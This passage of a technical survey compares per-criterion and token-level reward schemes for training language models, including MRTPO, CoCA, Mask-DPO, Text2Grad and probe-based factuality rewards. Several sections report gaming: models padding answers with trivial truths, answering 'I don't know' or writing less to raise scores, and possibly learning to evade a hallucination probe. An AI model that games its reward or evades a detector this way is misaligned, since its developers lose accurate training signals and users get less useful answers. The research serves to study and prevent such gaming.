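| Token | From the oven rule | From the dough rule | Total, separate weights | Total, uniform or shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, near, the (each) | −0.63 | +0.63 | 0 | 0 |
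| dough | −0.63 | +2.46 | +1.83 | 0 |
| oven | −2.46 | +0.63 | −1.83 | 0 |

The two advantages sum to zero, so they cancel at every token whenever both criteria use the same weights, whether those are uniform or carefully chosen. Giving each criterion its own weights penalizes "oven" and rewards "dough".

The separation is incomplete, since "dough" still gets −0.63 from an unrelated rule. But the uniform half preserves some credit for earlier tokens that led to the outcome, which strict localization would remove. Replay can sometimes find these tokens too. When Zhai and colleagues applied it to tool calls, most of the distance for correctness was in the reasoning about which call to make.

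MRTPO phases in the weights over the first ten training steps and scales them down if the redistributed part becomes larger than the uniform part across the batch. It replays a response only for criteria on which the group's scores vary, and its training steps take 10% to 20% longer than GDPO's.

### Results on three tasks

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on writing database queries from questions (text-to-SQL), following instructions with five to thirteen constraints each, and calling tools. The query task has three rewards, for format, for running without an error and for returning the right result. Tool calling has two, for format and correctness. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between training runs:

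| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, 3B | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| Text-to-SQL, 7B | 70.93 ± 0.32 | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, standard tests | 78.04 ± 0.84 | 79.30 ± 1.69 | 80.05 ± 1.00 |
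| Tool calling, 1.5B, user-contributed tests | 64.80 ± 0.55 | 67.05 ± 2.40 | 68.66 ± 0.92 |
| Tool calling, 3B, standard tests | 81.81 ± 0.76 | 82.42 ± 0.50 | 82.55 ± 1.17 |
| Tool calling, 3B, user-contributed tests | 69.31 ± 0.11 | 68.86 ± 0.41 | 69.58 ± 0.66 |

They list three runs per method for text-to-SQL and five for the other two tasks. (For the 3B tool-calling model, some of the averages are arithmetically possible with three runs but not with five.)

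MRTPO has the highest average in every row. Most of its margins over GDPO are about as large as the variation between runs, and the 7B text-to-SQL result is the clearest exception. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the gain grows with the number of rewards, based on IFBench, one of the four instruction-following benchmarks, where MRTPO beat GDPO by 2.4 and 3.2 points. Averaged across all four benchmarks, MRTPO gained only 1.2 and 0.7 points, less than its gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points in text-to-SQL, which has far fewer criteria.

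The effect on training speed is clearer. After ten training steps on tool calling, the 1.5B model used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. The format depends on a few tags, and uniform weights give those tags only a small share of the format reward. GDPO caught up later, so localization mainly sped up learning of the format.

### How much of the gain comes from separating the criteria

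Comparing MRTPO with GDPO can't show whether giving each criterion its own tokens helps, because the benefit might come from concentrating credit on tokens that are important in general, such as the words of the query rather than the reasoning before it. Zhai and colleagues therefore tried two other weightings on the 7B text-to-SQL model. In one, they shuffled MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response. In the other, they replayed all the criteria together and distributed the summed advantage using one shared set of token weights.

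| Token weights | Average accuracy | Difference from GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GDPO) | 71.55 | |
| Shuffled | 71.03 | −0.52 |
| One profile for all criteria | 72.56 | +1.01 |
| A profile for each criterion (MRTPO) | 73.15 | +1.60 |

Shuffling MRTPO's weights changed only their positions, not their values, yet it removed the whole gain, so the gain depends on where the weights are placed. A profile shared by all criteria recovered 1.01 of the 1.60 points (63%). Giving each criterion its own profile added the other 0.59 points (37%). Of MRTPO's experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether localization can replace separate task heads.

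This part is also less certain. Zhai and colleagues don't report how much the shared profile's results varied. Assuming three runs, as for the main results, the gap of 0.59 would be nearly four standard errors if the shared profile varied as little as MRTPO, but fewer than two if it varied as much as the most variable method they ran on this model. MRTPO tied with the shared profile on one of the six benchmarks and beat it on the other five, but one of those, BIRD, accounted for more than 40% of the total difference.

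A joint replay also changes much more of the prompt than removing one block does, so its weights probably reflect more of the general effect of added text, which MRTPO's contexts were designed to exclude. Some of the 0.59 points might therefore come from cleaner weights rather than from separating the profiles. I think separate profiles probably help on this task, by somewhere between very little and one point.

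### Where the distance falls

In instruction following, the right location is often known, because each constraint's checker reads a particular part of the response. A rule about the closing phrase, for example, concerns only the last few words. Zhai and colleagues replayed 192 responses from each of two models and measured how much of each constraint's distance fell on the part its checker reads:

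| Constraint | Share of distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Share of tokens | Share of distance, Qwen3-4B | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% | 41.4% | 4.0% |
| Quotation marks | 12.3% | 1.1% | 19.6% | 1.1% |
| Keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% | 68.8% | 45.7% |
| All satisfied constraints | 27.6% | 10.1% | 33.0% | 11.7% |
| All violated constraints | 17.7% | 9.5% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

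For satisfied constraints, about 30% of the distance fell on the tokens that the constraint's checker reads, which made up roughly a tenth of the response. That is nearly three times the share that uniform weights would give them. But only half of the advantage follows the distance, and the other half is spread uniformly, so these tokens received about a fifth of a satisfied constraint's advantage. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, their share was $0.5 \times 10.1\% + 0.5 \times 27.6\% \approx 19\%$. The other four fifths went to tokens that the checker never reads, so the separation is much weaker than between task heads.

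Some of that credit may be deserved, since earlier words can prepare for a closing phrase or a keyword. The measurements don't separate this useful credit from noise. Zhai and colleagues report that the distances for different constraints on the same response are only weakly correlated, so the profiles differ even though they are diffuse.

When a response violates a constraint by leaving something out, the distance tends to rise where the missing text belongs. For example, if a response should be in quotation marks but isn't, the distance rises at its first token. The distance can therefore locate some omissions, which the discriminator's labels don't, but training still can't reinforce the missing token because it isn't in the response.

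### Does a changed prediction show responsibility?

The distance measures how much a token's prediction depends on the criterion's text, not how much the token contributed to the verdict. Suppose a model ignores the rule "Do not insult the user" and is just as likely to write "idiot" with the rule as without it. The distance at "idiot" is zero, so the insult gets only its uniform half of the penalty. Replay depends on the model already responding to a criterion, so it could be least useful for the rules the model most needs to learn.

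He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, found a different problem in mathematical reasoning. They replayed 400 solutions under two opposite verdicts, once with a prompt that lavishly praised the solution as correct and once with a prompt that condemned it as wrong. Among tokens whose predictions shifted noticeably under both verdicts, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction. If these shifts revealed a token's part in success or failure, the two verdicts should often have produced opposite shifts.

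The largest changes occurred at words such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", which a writer could easily replace. Changes were very small at digits and operators, which contain the calculation. He et al. obtained similar results using correct and incorrect reference solutions instead of the verdicts.

They then tested the direction of the shifts in training by replacing the sign of the advantage with the sign of the shift for the tokens with the largest shifts, up to 5% of all tokens. Training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the model ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". Giving strongly shifted tokens slightly less credit than the rest worked best. It raised the average score on five competition benchmarks from 49.0% under GRPO to 53.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 71.2% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B. Oddly, giving those tokens slightly more credit also beat GRPO, though by less.

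MRTPO gives more credit to tokens with large changes, so the two results seem to conflict. MRTPO is partly protected because it takes only the size of the change from the replay, while the verifier determines the sign. Its contexts also differ by one specific block, whereas He and colleagues compared a bare prompt with one that had extra text. Finally, a reference query points to a particular column name in a short answer, while a verdict on thousands of tokens of reasoning doesn't identify any specific part. I find this the most plausible explanation, but no experiment has tested it. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that disagreement between predictions with and without a reference reliably indicates whether a token is correct.

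Other methods use a more direct test than whether the prediction changed. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) weights each token by how much its update should raise the reward. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model its response and prompts it to remove whatever satisfies a criterion. Tokens to which the model then assigns a probability below 10% count as relevant. This identifies the words that would have to be removed, which is closer to the basis of the verdict.

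Xia and colleagues use the result to protect good passages in responses that score poorly overall. In one example, two of four responses meet a minor criterion, but both score slightly below the group's average because of other criteria, so GRPO penalizes the words that met that criterion. More than a quarter of their training samples contained a criterion suppressed in this way. Their method cancels the penalty on those words or turns it into a small reward. It beat GRPO by 3.3 points on average with Qwen3-4B. However, the method also trains the model on criteria that no response in the group met, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the penalties.

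### The same test with criteria that a language model judges

MRTPO's training used only rewards that programs checked, its largest model had 7B parameters, and none of its criteria was factuality or harm. Zhu and colleagues extended the approach to medical and scientific questions with CoCA, which also appeared in October 2026. They used an 8B model and rubrics that a language model judged. CoCA gives each criterion its own advantage and replays the response with and without that criterion. Only the two criteria with the largest advantages get their own token weights. For the others, every token gets the same weight.

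They ran almost the same comparison of weights as Zhai and colleagues. Both sets of results are averages in per cent:

| Token weights | MRTPO, text-to-SQL, 7B | CoCA, medicine and science, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 71.55 | 60.3 |
| Shuffled | 71.03 | 53.1 |
| One shared profile | 72.56 | 61.7 |
| Separate profiles | 73.15 | 64.5 |

The order is the same, but here separation accounts for 2.8 of the 4.2 points, or two thirds. Separate profiles did better than the shared one on all seven benchmarks. This is the stronger evidence that giving each criterion its own tokens helps. Separation may well help more with rubrics for open questions, since one answer can meet some criteria and fail others in different sentences. In more than half of the cases that Zhu and colleagues checked in the medical data, a response's overall advantage had the opposite sign to its advantage on at least one criterion.

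The experiment's results warrant caution because no spread between runs was published and because the comparison changes two things at once. The shared profile is an average of the separate ones, so it is flatter than they are as well as shared.

The result also depends heavily on how one measures the change in prediction. CoCA uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When Zhu and colleagues replaced it with one version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average fell to 59.2%, lower than with uniform weights. When they used the signed change in the chosen token's log-probability instead, the average fell to 54.2%, lower than the untrained model's 55.3%.

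On the same test questions, they also compared which criteria the model met before and after training. On the medical questions, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria that the original model had failed, compared with 36.7% for GRPO with uniform weights. It failed 8.6% of the criteria that the original model had met, compared with 10.8% for GRPO. On the scientific questions, these failure rates were 7.6% and 9.5%. Localization therefore reduced losses on previously met criteria by about a fifth. These rates pool all the criteria in a rubric, from factual content to advice on when to see a doctor, so they don't show which kinds of criteria the model got worse at meeting.

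## Local rewards for factuality and harm compared with whole-response rewards

No simple program can check an ordinary answer for factuality or harm. A language model usually scores factuality by comparing the answer's statements with documents, and a harm score comes from a judgement about the answer's content. Developers have trained models on both criteria, some with local rewards and others with one score per response.

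### From claims to token rewards

A factuality scorer often evaluates an answer claim by claim. A language model extracts the claims, a search retrieves documents about each one, and a language model checks whether the documents support it. For example, the answer "Yeast is a fungus. It feeds on sugar and gives off oxygen." makes three claims, and the last is false because yeast gives off carbon dioxide. A whole-response reward can be the share of correct claims, which is two thirds here.

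A local reward has to apply each verdict to the tokens it concerns, which takes more care. The extracted claim would be "Yeast gives off oxygen", but those words don't occur together in the answer. Penalizing the whole sentence would also penalize the correct words about sugar.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) splits the response into sentences and extracts claims from each one, which makes the claims easier to trace back. The model being trained does this itself and checks each claim against a reference document. Its judgments of truthfulness and informativeness become token rewards. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) assigns rewards by sentence, so every token gets its sentence's reward, plus two rewards that apply to the whole response. The design includes a whole-response control, obtained by setting the weight of the sentence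 reward to zero.

The size of the rewards also affects how much the model writes. *BALTO* (2026) warns that penalties alone may lead to shorter, less informative answers, while a fixed bonus for every correct fact may lead to padding. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If the reward is −1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, adding the claim has an expected reward of −0.3, so the model is better off leaving it out. If the reward for a true claim is raised to +1, the expected reward becomes +0.4, and the model is better off including the claim whether or not the user asked for it.

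### Mask-DPO: training on part of each response

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen reference model. Since it treats each response as a unit, it also makes a false sentence in the preferred response more likely and a true sentence in the rejected response less likely.

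Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those sentences out of the calculation. They sample several answers to each question, and an annotation model called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence as correct or incorrect. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences form a pair. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{\text{correct } s \,\in\, y_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{\text{incorrect } s \,\in\, y_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\Big),$$

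where $\pi(s)$ is the probability of sentence $s$ given the prompt and the text before it. Ordinary DPO has the same loss, but its sums run over all the sentences.

This is strict localization for a single criterion. The mask depends only on truth, so training on a preferred answer about dough would also make the true but irrelevant sentence about Paris more likely.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. They also trained it without the mask, which provides a proper whole-response control. The sentence counts and the first percentage below come from ANAH-v2, and the second percentage comes from FactScore, an evaluator that splits answers into small facts.

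| | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct, ANAH-v2 | Share correct, FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO without the mask | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The sentence counts fit the argument for localization. Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the incorrect sentences but added no correct ones, as one would expect if it also penalizes true sentences in rejected answers. The model wrote 101 more correct sentences with the mask than without it.

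The size of the benefit is less certain. The mask adds 9.1 percentage points when measured by ANAH-v2, which also labelled the training data, but only 2.1 points when measured by FactScore. The number of correct facts per answer, also measured by FactScore, is almost the same with the mask (5.90) as without it (5.71). The choice of annotator also mattered. FactTune, an earlier method that uses ordinary DPO with FactScore labels, reached 56.8% on the ANAH-v2 measure, 11.6 points below ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2 labels.

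Gu and colleagues also tested the masked model on 183 requests for biographies, a task that wasn't in its training data. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The number of incorrect facts per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so the model became more accurate partly by writing less. FactTune reached nearly the same share, 38.0%, with 15.9 correct facts per answer. The main results don't measure relevance or helpfulness, so it's unclear whether users would prefer the new answers.

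### Text2Grad: span rewards from written critiques

A critique in ordinary language can cover any criterion and point to particular words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o reason about a response, write a critique, and quote the spans that were good or poor according to the critique. They trained an 8B model to produce the critique and the quotations together. During reinforcement learning, each token in a good span gets +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO computes the advantages with generalized advantage estimation, so earlier tokens receive part of the reward given to later ones.

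The quotations don't always fit the critique. In one example, the critique is that a summary of a Reddit post omits the writer's worry that publishers may reject the manuscript, but the spans marked as poor are two phrases that do appear in the summary, "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The model has to mark something, so the penalty applies to words that may be accurate.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with PPO trained on one score per response. They also tested a version in which GPT-4o marked the spans without reasoning first:

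| Test | PPO, one score | Spans marked without reasoning | Spans marked after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code (tasks solved) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the full method beat PPO by 2.3 points. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the score by 6.1 points, which put span rewards well below PPO with a single score. Both versions use the same kind of span reward, so label quality determined whether localization helped or hurt.

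Labelling more tokens did not help either. When Wang and colleagues labelled about 70% of the tokens in the summaries instead of about 30%, many of the extra labels fell on function words such as "the", and ROUGE-L dropped to 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning (0.195).

Even the better labels are unreliable on open questions. In the data behind the AlpacaEval results, GPT-4o marked as poor only 46% of the tokens that the reward model had marked, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than coverage, because a missed fault provides no signal while a false alarm pushes training in the wrong direction. A precision of 46% is low by that standard, but it may still be enough because false alarms that vary at random partly cancel out over many responses.

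The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the two versions also use different reward models. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) separates these factors for general preferences. It trains one reward model on segments of a few words and another on whole responses, then uses each to give rewards at the other's level. Using the segment model to give only one score per response did slightly worse than ordinary whole-response training. Using the whole-response model to score segments did worse than using the segment model to score them. On this evidence, local rewards help when the reward model was trained on short passages, and such a model has no advantage if its output is reduced to one score per response.

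Text2Grad also merges its criteria before training. The policy gets the same −1 whether a span was marked down for being false, off topic or badly phrased. The method can therefore be used to test whether local feedback improves answers, but not whether keeping the criteria separate stops them from interfering with each other.

### Detectors inside the model

Checking every claim with a language model and a web search is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these checks with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe finds the spans that contain factual claims, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labeled the probes' training data. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had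 scored everything.

The method's probes locate faults precisely, but the reward applies to separate text rather than to the faulty tokens. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes this text to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so an accurate but irrelevant correction earns little. Each correction therefore gets a single reward for several criteria, as a short response would under a whole-response reward.

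This arrangement avoids some difficulties with span rewards. Nobody has to decide which word in a false sentence to penalize, and the model can add missing information because it writes new text. However, training teaches the model to repair claims after writing them, and affects the original answers only indirectly.

The results show how large that difference is. With Gemma-3-12B-IT, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

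- 35 percentage points come from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model is writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more careful;
- 13 points come from the corrections themselves;
- 10 points come from changes in the trained model's ordinary answers.

The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections, so much of the benefit comes from finding doubtful claims during generation, without changing the weights. The probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and the trained model handled 58% of those properly.

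Prasad and colleagues checked for side effects more thoroughly than most. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't become more accurate by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The main comparisons don't include a model trained with a whole-response factuality reward, so they can't show that locating the claims was necessary.

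A model trained against a detector may also learn to evade it. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. When later applied to the trained model's activations, the probes ranked corrections about equally well, which suggests that the model had not learned to evade them.

### Whole-response rewards with detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, check individual claims but combine the verdicts into one score for the response. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported by evidence, the reward is

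$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats the reference answer}).$$

The first term is roughly the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, and is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The third term is meant to correct an obvious weakness in the first two. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the model said in one sentence that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

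They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and varied the terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
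| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as factuality produced the highest factual accuracy but the worst answers. Adding a relevance reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points over factuality alone and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The two criteria improved together even though both applied to every token. Detail and relevance competed, however, and the weight $\lambda$ controlled the balance between them.

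These figures also suggest caution about Mask-DPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the same base model with ordinary DPO on pairs chosen for factual accuracy. The share of supported claims reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. Mask-DPO chooses its pairs in a similar way, and its mask does not reward relevance.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise combines a factuality reward with rewards for general quality and format, plus a penalty for excessive length.

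### One verdict per response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a coarser reward. A language model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and assigns 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so a response with twenty correct claims and one error gets the same reward as one with twenty errors.

They compared this binary reward with a graded one, the share of claims that VeriScore, an automatic claim checker, finds to be supported. Both used GRPO on Qwen3-8B:

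| | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect answers, short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten other-skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors more and preserved other skills better. Much of its advantage on short questions comes from answers of "I don't know", which contain no contradiction and therefore score 1. On long biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed about three quarters of its incorrect claims, although the reward never identified them. Repeated sampling can provide that information, as it did for the boiling-point answers, because a false claim tends to appear in responses that fail.

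A small example shows why the binary reward is harder to exploit. The last column adds up local rewards of +1 for each true claim and −1 for each false one:

| Answer | Share correct | Binary reward | Sum of local rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four true claims, one false | 0.80 | 0 | +3 |
| The same, with fifteen trivial truths added | 0.95 | 0 | +18 |
| Four true claims | 1.00 | 1 | +4 |
| "I don't know" | no claims | 1 | 0 |

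Padding an answer with trivial truths raises the graded score and raises the local total even more. It doesn't change the binary reward, which improves only when the false claim is removed. But the binary reward is the same for four true claims as for "I don't know". With a weak drift penalty of 0.001, the model exploited this by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented it.

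The comparison between the two rewards is not entirely fair to graded scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their graded reward as measuring factuality alone, without the relevance term that repaired the win rate in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 also failed to preserve answer quality, so a binary reward is not enough by itself to do so. Judging the whole response for contradictions probably helped too.

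### Finer scores and finer placement

The two whole-response studies show that a more detailed factuality score can make training worse, but neither tested local rewards. How detailed a score is and where the reward is applied are separate choices. A developer could apply a pass-or-fail verdict to one sentence or a graded score to the whole response.

All three factuality methods with separate before-and-after counts used biographies as a test, which allows a rough comparison:

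| Method | Reward applies to | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO | sentences | 30.3% → 39.4% | 16.8 → 12.2 |
| GRPO, factuality and relevance | whole response | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| GRPO, binary reward | whole response | 23.8% → 54.2% | 8.8 → 8.6 |

The whole-response methods improved accuracy by two to three times as many points and lost few or no correct claims. The first two started from the same model, but the evaluators, training questions and form of training differed. The form of training probably matters most, since Mask-DPO learns from pairs collected once, while GRPO keeps sampling from the current model. In the binary-reward study, whole-response DPO reduced incorrect claims in long answers by only 8.5 points, compared with 21.3 for GRPO with the graded score. Localization may help within DPO, as the masked and unmasked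 runs suggest, but it may matter less than fresh samples and a reward that is hard to exploit.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that finer rewards work better. Local factuality rewards need accurate labels and a separate incentive for the model to stay relevant. With enough samples, a whole-response reward can identify many of the false claims without a mask or a map from claims to tokens.

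### Harm together with helpfulness

There is less research on local harm rewards. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains a monitor that scores the harmfulness of each token during generation, so that a service can stop a harmful response early. In an additional experiment, these scores determine how strongly DPO penalizes each token of a rejected response. GPT-4.1 rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained with ordinary DPO, which uses only whole-response preferences, and about as helpful. Only the harm signal is local, since the model still learns helpfulness from preferences between complete responses.

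Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, also penalize only the high-risk tokens of rejected responses and report better safety with little loss of helpfulness. They compute each token's risk score from the ratio of the current model's probability for that token to the reference model's. That ratio measures how far training has moved the token's probability, not how harmful the token is, so a harmful word that was always likely could have a ratio near 1 and get a low score.

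*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) argues that alignment acts mainly on a small subset of tokens. This would make sense for refusals, where the opening words largely determine what follows. If the paper is right, a local penalty needs to cover only a few tokens.

Other developers handle the conflict between safety and helpfulness by scoring the whole response. The method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives each response one score for safety and one for helpfulness, then combines them so that a completely unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a safe refusal that offers no help earns little. The model earns the most by helping as far as it safely can and offering a safe alternative when it can't fully help.

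Independent span rewards can't reproduce that veto, because the value of a helpful sentence depends on whether the rest of the response is safe. Suppose a response has nine helpful sentences worth +1 each and one dangerous sentence worth −1. Under strict localization, the nine sentences are still rewarded and the response totals +8. That is a good outcome if the fault is an insult that could be deleted. But if the nine sentences prepare the reader to carry out the dangerous step, training should discourage them too. It should also discourage sentences that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

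*AlphaAlign* (2025) separates the criteria by prompt instead. Its safety reward favours refusals of malicious requests and penalizes refusals of benign ones. Only above-average answers to benign prompts earn an additional helpfulness reward, so complying with a malicious request is never rewarded as helpful. The developers don't have to find any spans, but they must know which prompts are malicious. Separating the criteria by prompt also doesn't address insults or false claims in answers to harmless questions.

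No known study uses span rewards to train for factuality, relevance and harm together. Fine-grained RLHF used a separate model for harm, and the token-level DPO methods localize only harm.

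## How criteria still interfere after their rewards are localized

Criteria can still affect each other even when a scorer finds every fault in a response, no two faults share a token, and each penalty stays inside its own span. This is because the same weights produce every token, the model conditions later spans on earlier ones, and one decision about what to include can affect several criteria.

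### Shared weights

At each position the trunk computes a vector $h$, called the hidden state, and the output layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wh$. If the model samples token $y$ from the probabilities $p$, the gradient of that token's log-probability is

$$\nabla_W \log \pi(y) = (e_y - p)\, h^\top,$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for every other token. The difference $\delta = e_y - p$ is the prediction error, so each entry of the gradient is one entry of $\delta$ times one entry of $h$. To get the inner product of two tokens' gradients, we multiply matching entries and add them up:

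$$\sum_{v,j} (\delta_{1,v}\, h_{1,j})(\delta_{2,v}\, h_{2,j}) = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)\,(h_1 \cdot h_2).$$

The result is the product of two similarities, one between the prediction errors and one between the hidden states. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) uses this factorization to study how penalizing wrong answers lowers the probability of right ones. Training also multiplies the product by the two tokens' advantages. Localization changes only those advantages, so even perfect token weights of the kind Zhai and colleagues compute would leave both similarities unchanged.

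For example, suppose a vocabulary of three words has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at two positions, and the model samples the first word at both. The prediction error at each position is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), and the dot product of the two errors is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the hidden states have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the gradients' inner product is 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304.

Now suppose one token belongs to a factuality span with an advantage of +1 and the other to a relevance span with an advantage of −1. By itself, the factuality update would raise its token's log-probability by 0.38 per unit of step size. The relevance update lowers that same log-probability by 0.304, leaving a net increase of 0.076. This cancels 80% of the intended change, even though neither advantage is applied to the other's token.

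The outcome depends on which words the model was choosing between:

| Sampled words | Product of errors | Inner product | Change at the factuality token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same candidates | 0.38 | 0.304 | +0.076 |
| First word at one position, second at the other | −0.42 | −0.336 | +0.716 |
| No candidates in common | 0 | 0 | +0.38 |

In the middle row the updates help each other, because penalizing the second word raises the first. Many pairs of tokens in ordinary text are closer to the last row. In the dough answer, the model probably chose "five" from a list of numbers and "idiot" from a list of nouns for people, so the output layer hardly connects them, however similar their hidden states are. Commas and words such as "the" are more prone to interference because they are candidates almost everywhere. Confident predictions are less prone to it because their errors are small.

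*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calculates that the product for two different words at a single position with $M$ equally likely candidates is $-1/M$ times the squared length of the hidden state. For the same word twice, the formula gives a factor of $1 - 1/M$. With ten candidates the factors are −0.1 and 0.9, so repeated words account for the strongest links.

Experimental results are consistent with this. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports that tokens influence each other's updates when they are the same word, when the model's predictions for them are uncertain, or when their hidden states are aligned. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies preference training that lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. A score based on the similarity of the two responses' hidden states predicted this drop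 better than other similarity measures did.

When each criterion has its own output head with matrix $W_k$, a factuality token contributes no gradient to the relevance matrix, so the inner product of the two criteria's gradients in the output layers is zero. It is usually nonzero when the criteria share one output layer.

Separate output heads don't prevent interference in the shared layers, so a language model and a multi-task network are alike in those layers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives the gradient passed down to the hidden state as $W^\top \delta$, and separate heads would only replace $W$ with a per-head $W_k$.

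Training needs some of this interaction. If updates at different tokens never affected each other, penalizing one insult would do nothing to prevent the next. It also lets errors in credit cancel across a group of responses, as they did for the words "Water boils at".

Lin and colleagues try to remove only the harmful part. They reduce the penalty on a token in a wrong answer when its hidden state resembles those in right answers. With Qwen3-4B, their method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for GRPO. The method compares hidden states but not prediction errors, so it can also reduce the penalty on tokens that share no candidates with the right answers. Apart from a safeguard against long responses, correctness was the only criterion in these tests, so the results don't show whether the method would keep factuality and relevance from interfering with each other.

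### Gradients measured by type of token

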